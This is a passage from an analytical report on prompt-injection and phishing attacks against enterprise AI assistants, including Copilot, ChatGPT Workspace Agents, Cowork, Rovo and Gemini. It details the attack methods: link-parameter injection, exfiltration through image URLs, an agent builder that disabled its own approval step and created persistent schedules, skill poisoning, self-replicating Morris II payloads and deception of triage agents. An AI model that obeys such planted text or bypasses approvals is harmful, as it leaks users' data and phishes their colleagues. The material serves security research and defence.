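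Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment whose result seems to count against Permiso. They showed 4,927 adults, representative of the US population, answers to nine search questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but some were told that AI had produced it and others that it came from a traditional search. On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they thought it came from AI.

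However, Li and Aral compared AI with a search engine, which people may trust much more than an email from a stranger. Their trust in an assistant could fall between the two. Trust in AI also varied around the average. People who often used AI trusted its answers more than other participants did, as did people who had worked in technology and those with college degrees. Employees who routinely ask Copilot to summarise their email probably resemble these groups.

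Li and Aral also found that people trusted an AI answer more when it included references with links, and that broken or invented links had the same effect as real ones. This makes the false citation in Bargury's bank fraud look more dangerous, because a reference can reassure people who never open it.

There is better evidence that personal details make phishing more convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 phishing emails written by a language model. They tended to find an email less suspicious the more personal it seemed, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that about 40% of recipients of AI-written emails said personal details had increased their trust, compared with about 20% for emails by human experts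 and none in the control group. Both studies used emails, but they suggest that a false alert would be more believable if Copilot added something from the employee's own Teams messages.

None of these studies directly measures whether people trust an assistant's summary more than the email behind it. To test this, researchers would have to show one group a false alert in an email and another group the same alert in a summary of that email, then count who clicked or entered a password. Bethany and colleagues' university experiment shows that this is practical. If 1% of people entered data after reading the email, as they did in that experiment when the message came from an unknown colleague, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2%. The two groups together would be about half the size of that experiment.

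## Phishing links that open the company's own AI assistant

Employees learn to check where a link leads before they click it. The most useful part of the address is the *domain*, such as example.com, which identifies the site. The links in Permiso's false security alerts led to a destination the attacker chose, so a careful reader could have noticed an unfamiliar domain. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also demonstrated attacks whose links led to real Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian sites, so an employee who checked the domain would have correctly concluded that the site was genuine.

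The danger was in the part of the address after the domain, which can contain text for the site to use. For example, a link can open a search engine with the search already done. Some AI assistants accept questions in the same way. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes how ChatGPT put the text from a link into its chat box and submitted it without asking the user to confirm. Anyone who could get a person to click a link could therefore send ChatGPT a message as that person.

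These attacks work only on the genuine Copilot site, where the employee is already signed in and the assistant can read their emails. A fake Microsoft login page can collect a password, but a fake Copilot page has no access to those emails. Because the link leads to a real Microsoft domain, employees and software that judges links by their domain can't easily tell that it is malicious. Ho and colleagues' detector, for example, considered how rarely people visited the linked site, which would not help here because office workers visit Microsoft's sites all day.

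The attacker's text also arrives as the user's own message, a more favourable label than a planted email would get. The attacker doesn't have to guess what the employee will ask, or hope that the model treats a retrieved passage as an instruction.

### SearchLeak

On June 15, 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed an attack of this kind in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack targeted the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim had to be signed in and click one link, which could arrive by email, Teams, Slack or any other channel. The attack then depended on three faults.

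The search page treated the text in the link as instructions for Copilot as well as words to search for. Varonis calls this *parameter-to-prompt injection*, because a piece of text in a web address is called a parameter. In the demonstration, the instructions were to find an email and put its title into the address of a picture.

Microsoft had a safeguard against pictures in Copilot's answers. Once Copilot had finished writing an answer, Microsoft's software wrapped it so that the browser would display any web code as plain text. But Copilot's answers appear on the screen bit by bit, so the browser processed the code and requested the picture before the safeguard took effect. Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

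The browser would still block pictures from sites not listed in the page's content security policy. Bing was on the list, and it has a service that finds similar images when someone gives it a picture's address, which Bing's own servers then fetch. The attacker's link made the browser send Bing an address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the email's title. Bing requested that address, and the attacker's server recorded the title.

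Varonis points out that the attack needed all three faults, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. But fixing only one could leave the others available for the next attack. ReLeak later also extracted data through Bing, though perhaps through a different service.

The employee would have seen Copilot working for a moment and then, perhaps, an odd answer.

### What one click could reach

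Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, so an attacker could have asked for anything the employee could find there. Varonis lists:

- the titles and text of emails, including one-time passwords, other security codes and password reset links;
- calendar entries, with the people attending, the location, the agenda and any meeting notes;
- files in SharePoint and OneDrive, such as salary information, earnings reports and plans to buy another company.

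The published demonstration extracted the title of a single email, which contained a security code. The longer list is inferred from what Copilot could search. That inference is fairly safe because the attacker wrote the instructions and could have asked for something else.

One-time passwords are the most immediately useful item on the list. If an attacker already has an employee's password for another service that emails a code to confirm each sign-in, the attacker can try to sign in, which triggers the email, and then use SearchLeak to read the code. But such codes often expire within minutes, so the employee would have to click the link soon after the code is sent. The attack also couldn't obtain a code generated by an app on the employee's phone, because that code never passes through the mailbox.

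Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated June 4, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. Varonis described the flaw eleven days later, after Microsoft had fixed it. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft rated it critical but gave it a severity score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft had scored EchoLeak 9.3, though the database also gave that flaw 7.5.

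Varonis says that conventional link filters don't block such a link because the domain is trusted. That is plausible, though Varonis doesn't name any filter it tried. Varonis advises employees to inspect Microsoft 365 links that contain long strings of encoded text. Few people will manage this, since ordinary links to shared files can look much the same. It is easier to follow its other advice, which is to report Copilot if it starts searching your email without being asked. The attacker may already have the data by then, but the security team will know which account to investigate.

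### Related attacks and what they left behind

SearchLeak took data once and, as far as Varonis reports, left nothing running, but other attacks lasted longer. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026) concern Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes a deceptive sign-in made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes a link that made ChatGPT build a malicious agent.

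| Attack | Product and accounts | What the victim had to do | What remained after the window closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise; work accounts | Click a link while signed in | Only the data already stolen |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal; consumer accounts | Click a link while signed in | A session that went on sending data |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal; consumer accounts, with any apps connected to them | Click a link while signed in; for the memory change, ask Copilot to summarise a hostile web page | A request that ran to its end; altered memory until the user deleted it |
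| CoPhish | Microsoft work accounts, reached through a Copilot Studio chatbot | Click "Login", accept an app's request for permissions and enter a code | A token for using the account, and the app's recorded permissions |
| AgentForger | ChatGPT Workspace Agents; business and enterprise accounts | Click a link while signed in, with at least one app already connected | An agent that ran every five minutes |

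Reprompt was the first of the three Varonis attacks. Before Copilot Personal fetched a web page, a safeguard removed private data from the address, but it checked only the first request. When Varonis had Copilot do everything twice, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent the phrase on the second.

The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions. In Varonis' demonstration, the server requested in turn the user's local time, location, other personal details and a summary of the last conversation. The original link contained none of these requests, so examining it later would not have revealed what the attacker had taken. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. The flaw had not affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Varonis was surprised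 that the same kind of link worked in the enterprise search page, which was supposed to have stronger protection.

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, had a similar problem with its assistant, Rovo. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could start a Rovo conversation with an attacker's text, without warning that the text came from outside. The attacker didn't need to know which company the victim worked for, because Atlassian's site redirected the link to the victim's organisation. Rovo could search connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365, and its research agent could send what it found to outside websites. In Varonis' tests, Rovo followed the attacker's instructions with little or no persuasion. Atlassian has fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

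### CoSnitch, and asking Copilot about itself

In Varonis' account of CoSnitch, text in an ordinary link to Copilot Personal only filled the chat box, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers asked Copilot how a prompt could run without that step. Copilot replied that it couldn't. They kept asking why, and learned a little more about how the site worked from each explanation. In one of its refusals, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting for web addresses and said Microsoft had disabled it. The researchers added the setting to a link, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened.

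Varonis calls this method "meta-hacking". Copilot's answers saved the researchers a search, but Varonis doesn't explain how Copilot got the information. Language models often give confident but false accounts of their own software, and Copilot's account was partly false too. The setting still worked, which the researchers learned only by trying it.

Once the prompt ran, Copilot could search any apps the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and calendars. It then sent the results out by fetching a web address that contained them. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. This was the consumer version of Copilot, although Varonis writes of data leaving enterprises. An employer's data was therefore at risk mainly if an employee had connected a work account or kept work material in a personal one.

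Copilot can store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. Varonis tested an attack on this memory by hiding instructions in a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot added the attacker's text to its memory and returned a normal summary. Varonis says a malicious link could also change Copilot's memory, but its demonstration relied on the user asking for a summary.

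In one example, the planted memory made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless. The usual response to a break-in, changing the password and signing out of every device, wouldn't delete such a memory. The user has to find and delete it in Copilot's settings, and Varonis says many users don't know those settings exist. Embrace The Red describes a similar weakness in work accounts, which allowed lasting memory changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has since patched that weakness as CVE-2026-24299.

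Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301 and reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

### CoPhish, and permission without a password

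CoPhish used the Copilot name and a Microsoft address to make an older fraud, *consent phishing*, more convincing, and it didn't require tricking a language model.

Consent phishing abuses OAuth, a standard for giving an app limited access to an account. Suppose Dana wants a scheduling app to read her work calendar. If she gave the app her password, it could do everything she can do. OAuth is safer because she signs in on Microsoft's own page, so the app never receives her password. The page lists the permissions the app is requesting. If she accepts, Microsoft issues an *access token*, a piece of data that lets the app do only those things.

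A criminal can register an app too. The victim signs in on the real Microsoft page, so any second step, such as a code from a phone, succeeds. Barracuda's testers had needed a server between the chief executive and the login page to copy a session token. In consent phishing, Microsoft issues a token to the attacker's app because the victim has approved the app. Tokens expire, but the app keeps its permission until someone withdraws it.

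Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring software company, built a chatbot in Copilot Studio and published it on the tool's demonstration site, which has a Microsoft address. The page resembled Copilot and had a "Login" button. The chatbot's author could choose where the button led, and the team set it to open a permissions request from its own malicious app. After accepting, the user received a number from a genuine Microsoft service and typed it into the chat. The chatbot could then respond normally while an extra step in its sign-in process sent the token to an outside server. Microsoft's servers made that connection, so the user's computer had no record of it.

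This attack requires more than a single click and gives the victim more chances to notice it. The page showed the icon for Microsoft's Power Platform instead of Copilot's, and the consent page named an unfamiliar app.

To target an ordinary employee, the attacker had to register the app from an account in the same tenant, perhaps a hijacked one. The app could then request permission to read and send the employee's email. Administrators who manage apps were more exposed, because an outsider could target them and they could grant an app any permission available to a user. Microsoft had announced tighter default limits on consent for late October 2025, but these did not cover such administrators.

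TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft called CoPhish social engineering, which relies on deceiving a person, and said it would work on a fix. That description is accurate, but Microsoft also hosted the page and let a stranger choose where the page's login button led. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* calls CoPhish a campaign, but Datadog Security Labs describes a demonstration with a test user.

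To catch a chatbot altered in this way, an employer needs a record of the change. In a later post, Datadog Security Labs reports that Microsoft's logs had omitted some changes to Copilot Studio agents. Two of the four kinds of event that Datadog had reported to Microsoft were again being logged inconsistently.

### AgentForger, and the agent that stayed

ChatGPT's Workspace Agents can work in Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Teams and other services, and can run on a schedule. An employee makes one by describing it to the agent builder, then connects apps, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it. Zenity Labs found that a link could supply the description and start the builder, which then completed the remaining steps without asking the employee anything.

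In the demonstration, the builder attached apps that the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, so no permission request appeared. Outlook normally required approval before an agent sent email, but the builder turned off this requirement, as the text in the link instructed. The builder then published the agent and ran it in preview mode, which performed real actions in the employee's accounts.

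It also created a set of hourly schedules, staggered five minutes apart, so the agent ran 288 times a day. Each time, the agent checked the employee's mailbox for new emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The runs continued even if the employee closed the browser and never opened ChatGPT again.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes what the agent did when the researchers sent it tasks. The agent mapped the organisation's people, projects and Slack channels, and found the terms of a proposed merger and a file of employees' pay. It also searched Slack for passwords, but the researchers had presented that task as a graded technical exercise, which suggests that a plain request might not have worked.

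The agent could also phish the victim's colleagues. Zenity Labs told it to send a group message in Teams asking people to confirm their login for a new sign-in system. The message came from the employee's real account and linked to a fake Microsoft login page. The researchers also tested phishing in Slack and a request to approve a payment of $242,500. They don't report testing how many recipients would believe these messages.

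The result resembles lateral phishing, but without a sign-in to the employee's account from an unusual location, one of the signs that companies look for. Someone examining the employee's mailbox could still have found the attacker's incoming instructions and the agent's outgoing reports.

Zenity's July 23 announcement, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), says that any organisation using Workspace Agents was exposed before the fix. The degree of exposure would have varied. The employee who clicked needed access to the builder and at least one connected app. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent's reach also depends on permissions in the connected services and on what administrators have enabled.

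Zenity Labs classes the flaw as *cross-site request forgery*, an old kind of attack in which a link or web page makes a signed-in person's browser do something the person never chose. The flaw is much easier to fix than prompt injection in an email. An assistant has to read emails to be useful, but a website can wait to act on the text in a link until the user has seen it and pressed a button. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the feature that let a link supply the instructions, and that there was no sign of abuse. The removal stopped anyone from making new agents this way, but it would not by itself have stopped an agent that was already running, because such an agent got its instructions from emails in the mailbox.

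## AI agents that can send messages in the user's name

Zenity Labs' malicious agent could phish its victim's colleagues because ChatGPT's Workspace Agents can send messages as well as read them. If an assistant can only answer questions, planted text misleads the person asking, but if it can send messages, the text can also reach other people under the name of someone they know. A sent message may also trigger other software. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* points out that an agent's posts stay in a Teams channel's history, and that recipients' programs may fetch previews of the links in them.

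### Copilot Cowork and the message to oneself

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that reads and acts on an employee's data in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, using the employee's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. However, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) reports that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

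PromptArmor's attack used a *skill*, a file of reusable instructions for a particular kind of task. People find skills online and upload them, much as they might download a spreadsheet template. This one had 81 lines, of which five were malicious and looked about as long as the rest. Cowork loads skills automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive, so administrators have little oversight of them. The attack then went as follows:

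1. The employee uploaded the skill and later asked Cowork to review the week's work, which made the agent use it.
2. According to the planted lines, a service existed that could add document previews to the review. To use it, Cowork created a *pre-authenticated download link* for each file, an address that lets anyone who has it download the file.
3. Cowork put each of these links inside the address of a picture on the attacker's website, and sent the review with its pictures to the employee in Teams.
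4. When the employee opened the message, Teams requested the pictures. The attacker's server received the download links, and the attacker could fetch the files, which contained financial and personal data.

An employee who expanded the record of Cowork's actions would have seen that it had posted to Teams, but not what the message contained.

EchoLeak could take only text that was already in Copilot's context window. This attack only had to take a short address, which the attacker could then use to download the whole file.

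PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then repeated the attack with Opus 4.7 alone. The same planted text worked in both settings. Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, leaked more because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents and included every file from that week's Cowork sessions. The attack succeeded in all five trials, however the employee worded the request, as long as Cowork used the skill. With so few trials, the true success rate could be well below 100%. An attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five trials about once in twenty, though even a 55% success rate would be alarming.

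A skill is an unusually good place for an attacker to plant text, since the agent is supposed to follow what a skill says. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a search result, but that training is of little use against instructions in a file that the user installed for the agent to follow. PromptArmor may be right that the planted text could equally have come from a web page or a connected service, but the five-out-of-five result is only for a skill.

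*When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a later demonstration of the same weakness, in which a speaker from Altered Security showed skill poisoning in Cowork at the AltSecCON conference. Heil gives the example of a finance chief who has Cowork summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning without the IT department's knowledge.

PromptArmor quotes Microsoft's documentation but includes no response from Microsoft to the test. PromptArmor presented the problem as a design risk that customers should know they are accepting, rather than a single bug. It also reported a separate flaw to Microsoft, apparently the one described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, which let an attacker run commands in the agent's sandbox and take any data the agent could access.

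To guard against the file theft, PromptArmor advises administrators to reduce employees' access to files and block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. Blocking downloads stops the agent from creating the links, but people can then open those files only in a browser and can't print them or work on them in Word or Excel.

### Why a harmless action became harmful

Microsoft did not require approval for messages to oneself, presumably because their text tells nobody anything new. But such a message could contain pictures from outside websites, and opening it contacted those websites, which in effect made them recipients too.

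The other abilities were also harmless by themselves. Pictures make a summary easier to read, and download links help people share files. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack that PromptArmor demonstrated. For example, Microsoft could have made Teams block pictures from unknown sites in messages written by an agent. A company that assesses each feature separately can easily miss a danger that appears only when an agent uses several in a row.

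The risk of a message therefore depends partly on what the agent has already read. A reminder that Cowork writes after looking only at the user's calendar is much safer than the same reminder written after Cowork has loaded a stranger's file.

### Phishing from a company's own bots

Some agents will write to far more people than their own user. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, reports on a month of attacks against two Slack agents in production use, one for IT and security questions and one for programmers. In one attack, an agent posted a complete phishing message to a channel for all staff. This is a very direct form of insider phishing, and employees would especially expect an IT assistant to write to them about logins.

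Beede also found that the agents carried out some actions through *service accounts*, which belong to the software and had more rights than the person asking. For those actions, checking the user's own permissions, which is how Slack's and Microsoft's assistants are limited, gave no protection. In threads with several participants, the agents leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data.

At the same conference, Inti De Ceukelaire presented attacks on companies' customer service chatbots. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the work earned more than $50,000 in rewards within a few weekends, but they don't say which findings earned the money.

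Many of these chatbots can email a customer a copy of the conversation. One also let customers continue the conversation by email, but did not properly check the sender's address. De Ceukelaire emailed it an instruction under the victim's address, and the chatbot sent the victim a phishing email. The email came from the company's real support address, so a recipient who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong.

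De Ceukelaire also found attacks that worked against companies that verified senders. In one, an email named both the attacker and the victim as senders. The mail system verified the attacker's address, but the chatbot looked up the victim's account. Another attack used the victim's out-of-office reply. The attacker emailed the victim, giving the support desk's address as the sender and putting an instruction in the subject line. The automatic reply went to the real support desk and repeated the subject line, so the chatbot received the instruction in a genuine email from the victim.

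De Ceukelaire's victims were customers, so most of this is not insider phishing. But employees are also customers of their company's software suppliers, and an internal help desk can use the same kind of chatbot. The attacker's task is easier than with Cowork because a support chatbot is meant to talk to strangers, so nobody has to install a file or retrieve a planted message. The phishing email looks fairly easy to prevent, because a chatbot that could send only a fixed notice with a link to the conversation could not write one.

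### Notifications, and a "yes" to the wrong question

An attacker can also reach an assistant through a phone's notifications. SafeBreach, a company that sells security testing, published *Gemini's Secret Affair* on June 3, 2026. The paper is about the version of Gemini that reads notifications aloud on Android phones. When a user asked for their notifications, the text of each one entered Gemini's context window, so anyone who could make the phone show a notification, through Slack, WhatsApp, a text message or another app, could plant instructions there.

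In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message in which the victim's manager asked for some documents to be uploaded to a Google Drive folder. In another, Gemini attributed the fake message to the first real name it found among the notifications, so the attacker didn't need to know any of the victim's contacts. A user looking at the phone could check the original notification, but people tend to have messages read aloud when they can't look, for example while driving.

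SafeBreach also got Gemini to take actions, which was harder. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), an earlier study of attacks through calendar invitations, had described planted instructions that Gemini carried out only after the user's next reply. Google had since blocked this, and SafeBreach's first attempts all failed. The researchers found that Google's check seemed to compare the user's reply with Gemini's last question. If Gemini had asked whether to open a window and the user said yes, the check allowed Gemini to open it.

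The researchers therefore had Gemini ask two questions at once. The first, about opening a smart window in the victim's home, was in Chinese or in the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. The second was a harmless question in English. If the user answered "yes" to the English question, the check treated the answer as agreement to open the window. The researchers used the same method to plant a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory and to set up a daily task that read out the user's recent messages.

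SafeBreach reported the flaws to Google on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that an improved classifier stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence of real-world use. SafeBreach gives no success rates and describes no test on unsuspecting users, so it is unclear how many people would answer "yes" after hearing a burst of Chinese, though the version with the silent link gives them much less to notice.

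### Morris II and instructions that copy themselves

One assistant may later read a message that another assistant sent. If the planted text also contains an instruction to copy it into new messages, it could spread from mailbox to mailbox without further work by the attacker. Greshake and colleagues tested a simple version in 2023, in which an email led an assistant to request the user's contacts and address the same email to each of them. The mail program was a mock-up, and the researchers gave the model the email as a system prompt, the kind of text it is most likely to follow.

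Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, carried out a fuller test. A *worm* is a harmful program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and they called theirs Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II consists only of text. Write G for the model, x for the planted text, and w and y for the ordinary text around it. The attack works if

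G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x,

where ‖ means "followed by". The model's output contains the result the attacker wanted, called the payload, and also x itself, ready for the next model.

The researchers wrote their own email program for the test so that they would not release a worm into a real service. The program stored every email in a searchable database and gave the most relevant ones to the model when it wrote a reply. In the first version of the study it also sent replies automatically. Suppose Dana and a colleague, Lee, both use such a program:

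1. The attacker emails Dana, and Dana's program stores the email.
2. Lee writes to Dana about something related. The search retrieves the attacker's email as background for the reply.
3. The model writes a normal answer, adds private details from Dana's other emails, and copies the planted instructions.
4. Lee receives the reply, and Lee's program stores it. The next person who writes to Lee may get a copy.

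The planted text changes only what an email contains, so the attacker can't choose who receives the worm next. The private details therefore go to Dana's correspondents, not to the attacker. This makes Morris II better suited to embarrassing people or phishing than to stealing data. In some tests the payload was a phishing link presented as a way to book a meeting, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) includes a similar one. Lee would find such a link in a genuine reply from a colleague. A separate version of the worm hid its instructions in a picture and targeted a program that decided by itself whether to forward an email, so the worm could spread as soon as it arrived.

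In an updated study, Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public. They gave each employee a database of 100 emails plus the planted one, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write replies, expand drafts and compose new emails. When the search supplied 20 emails as background, about one in five replies and expanded drafts contained both private data and a full copy of the planted email's instructions. New emails did so less often because the software searched with only their subject lines. Few of these mentioned Enron, and the planted email opened with an encyclopedia's description of the company.

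A further test followed the text through 20 successive employees. Copying and data theft succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh employee, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the model received. The researchers gave the model the planted email at every step, so these figures measure how well the text survives copying and don't account for the chance that a search would miss the email.

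The one-in-five rate probably overstates the danger to a real mailbox. A search that picked 20 emails at random from about 100 would include the planted one a fifth of the time. Many office workers have thousands of emails, so a search of their mailboxes would be less likely to return the planted one.

This matters a great deal, because a worm grows only if each affected mailbox goes on to affect more than one other on average. That average is roughly

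R = n × s × p,

where n is the number of people who get an assistant-written email from the mailbox before someone removes the planted text, s is the share of them whose own assistants would store and search it, and p is the chance that an email carries a working copy. Suppose n is 40 and s is one half. With the study's p of 0.2, R is 4, and the worm spreads fast. If a larger mailbox reduced p to 0.02, R would be 0.4, and the worm would soon die out. The values of n and s are invented, but they show how much depends on retrieval. An attacker who knows what a company's employees write about can improve p, as the paragraph about Enron did.

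Cohen and colleagues also proposed a defence called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each draft with the emails the model has just read and warns the user if they are too similar, because a worm has to repeat a long passage. In the main test it caught every copy of the worm and gave a false alarm about once in 66 emails. It was less accurate on Hillary Clinton's published emails, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

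### Later tests, and real workplaces

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) found the approach still effective on Falcon3, a newer model from December 2024. The attack in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spread through files that agents keep between sessions. It passed between different agent systems in up to three steps with no human action.

The result closest to ordinary office work involves Microsoft 365 Copilot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* that a researcher hid instructions in a Word document that made Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file. That file could then affect the next document made from it. Microsoft had issued two fixes by the end of July 2026, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

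All of these were researchers' tests. *Invitation Is All You Need!* describes how a worm could spread through Gemini and Gmail, but the researchers did not run one. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware. They include spread between users among its seven stages, but their 36 cases mix studies with real incidents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible and was not "an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems".

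A large outbreak of Morris II would be hard to miss, since its emails contain a block of odd instructions and a list of private details. The Word attack is more worrying because a slightly wrong figure in a report looks like an ordinary mistake, and few people would search the file for hidden text.

### Approval before sending

The simplest defence is to have the user approve each message before it goes out. This would stop Morris II in most cases if people read their drafts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the copied instructions invisible, but they note that the private details would still be visible. Approval should also stop an agent from posting to all staff when nobody has asked it to.

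Human approval works only if the reviewer sees everything that matters, and De Ceukelaire found several ways to prevent this. An email can contain both a formatted and a plain-text version of its message. In one attack, the human reviewer saw an ordinary password reset request in one version, while the agent read instructions in the other. In another, the attacker typed a fake earlier exchange into an email, and the support desk's software displayed it as a message from a staff member who had approved a $4,200 refund. More careful reviewers would not have solved either problem. An approval screen that showed only the recipient and the text of the review would not have helped much in the Cowork attack either, because the employee had asked for that review and the danger was in the image URLs.

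A draft that looks normal can also leak data. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a hostile sender can extract information from someone's inbox even if that person must approve the reply. If a draft to one customer mentioned another's discount, Dana might approve it because the figure was correct, without asking whether this customer should see it.

People may also stop reading and click "approve" out of habit. This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Rehberger only suspected that people gradually switch off approval requests. The experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues showed how much people overlook, but not whether they overlook more after repeated approvals. Researchers could test this by slipping a harmless but obviously wrong message among each employee's first ten approvals and another among the approvals after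 the five hundredth, then comparing how many employees stop each one.

A user who approves 20 of an agent's messages a day will approve about 4,600 in a working year of 230 days. If one of them is malicious, the user will have learned from the other 4,599 that approving messages is safe.

Asking less often would make each request more noticeable. An agent could, for example, ask only when a message goes to someone new or contains an outside link. But the software maker then has to decide which messages are safe to send without asking, and Microsoft had included messages that users send to themselves.

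## AI tools that screen messages for phishing, and how they are deceived

Employees can report suspicious emails to their company's security team. A large company may get thousands of reports a week, most of them about harmless messages, and Microsoft says that checking one by hand can take up to 30 minutes. Security companies therefore sell AI tools that do the first check. Like Copilot, these tools have to read text written by strangers, who may include the attackers they are meant to detect.

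### How Microsoft's triage agent handles a report

Microsoft (2025) announced the general release of its Phishing Triage Agent at its Ignite conference. The agent starts work when an employee reports an email in Outlook:

1. It reads the email's text and metadata, such as the sender and recipients.
2. It opens links and attachments in an isolated environment and examines screenshots of them.
3. It consults Microsoft's records of known threats and searches the company's other security data for related activity.
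4. It gives a verdict with a written explanation. If it judges the report a false alarm, it closes the case. If it judges the email malicious, it leaves the case open for an analyst.

Analysts can correct a verdict, and the agent can store the correction as a lesson for similar emails.

The emails that reach this stage are often hard to classify. In a blog post on automating such checks, Microsoft assumes that a reported email has got past the filters and contains no known bad link or attachment, so the model has to judge the email's intent from its tone and context.

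Only a "harmless" verdict ends the matter without a person looking, and that is the verdict an attacker wants.

### How accurate the agent is

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial that Microsoft ran before the agent's general release. The agent judged 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious, and made no mistakes. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, however, it caught about 80% of malicious emails, and about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right. An agent with that catch rate would still catch all 11 malicious emails in the trial about 9% of the time.

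In Microsoft's sample from live operations, about 12% of reported emails were malicious, or about 119 in every 1,000. The agent would catch 95 of those 119 and close the other 24 as harmless. It would also flag about 24 harmless emails as malicious.

In the trial, 52 professional analysts working without the agent did no better. They caught 79% of malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. Analysts who read only the emails the agent flagged found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

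The trial also tested how the agent's errors affect analysts. The agent had made none, so the researchers created some by attaching a "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation to malicious emails. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts who worked without the agent missed 17%.

Bono concludes that having analysts recheck the emails the agent has cleared achieves little, because they tend to agree with it. A company could instead hide the agent's verdict from the analysts. At the trial's rates, analysts who couldn't see the verdict would find about 20 of the 24 wrongly cleared emails, compared with about 13 for those who could. But analysts who couldn't see it would also flag about 300 of the 857 harmless emails, compared with about 120 for those who could, so Bono's conclusion is reasonable for ordinary mail.

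The trial used ordinary reported emails, so it doesn't show how the agent copes with one written to mislead it.

### A suspect who writes part of the evidence

To reach Dana's assistant, a fraudster has to guess what Dana will ask, but they can reach a screening tool just by sending an email that someone finds suspicious. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) makes a similar point about security logs, which record activity on a company's systems. Logs are designed to record attackers' own text, so an attacker can get instructions to an AI tool that analyses the logs by including them in an attack.

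Text planted in an email can give the model an order, such as to call the email safe, or false evidence, such as a claim that another filter has already approved it. False evidence can lead to the wrong verdict even when the model follows its developer's instructions and weighs everything in the email.

### Hidden text in real phishing emails

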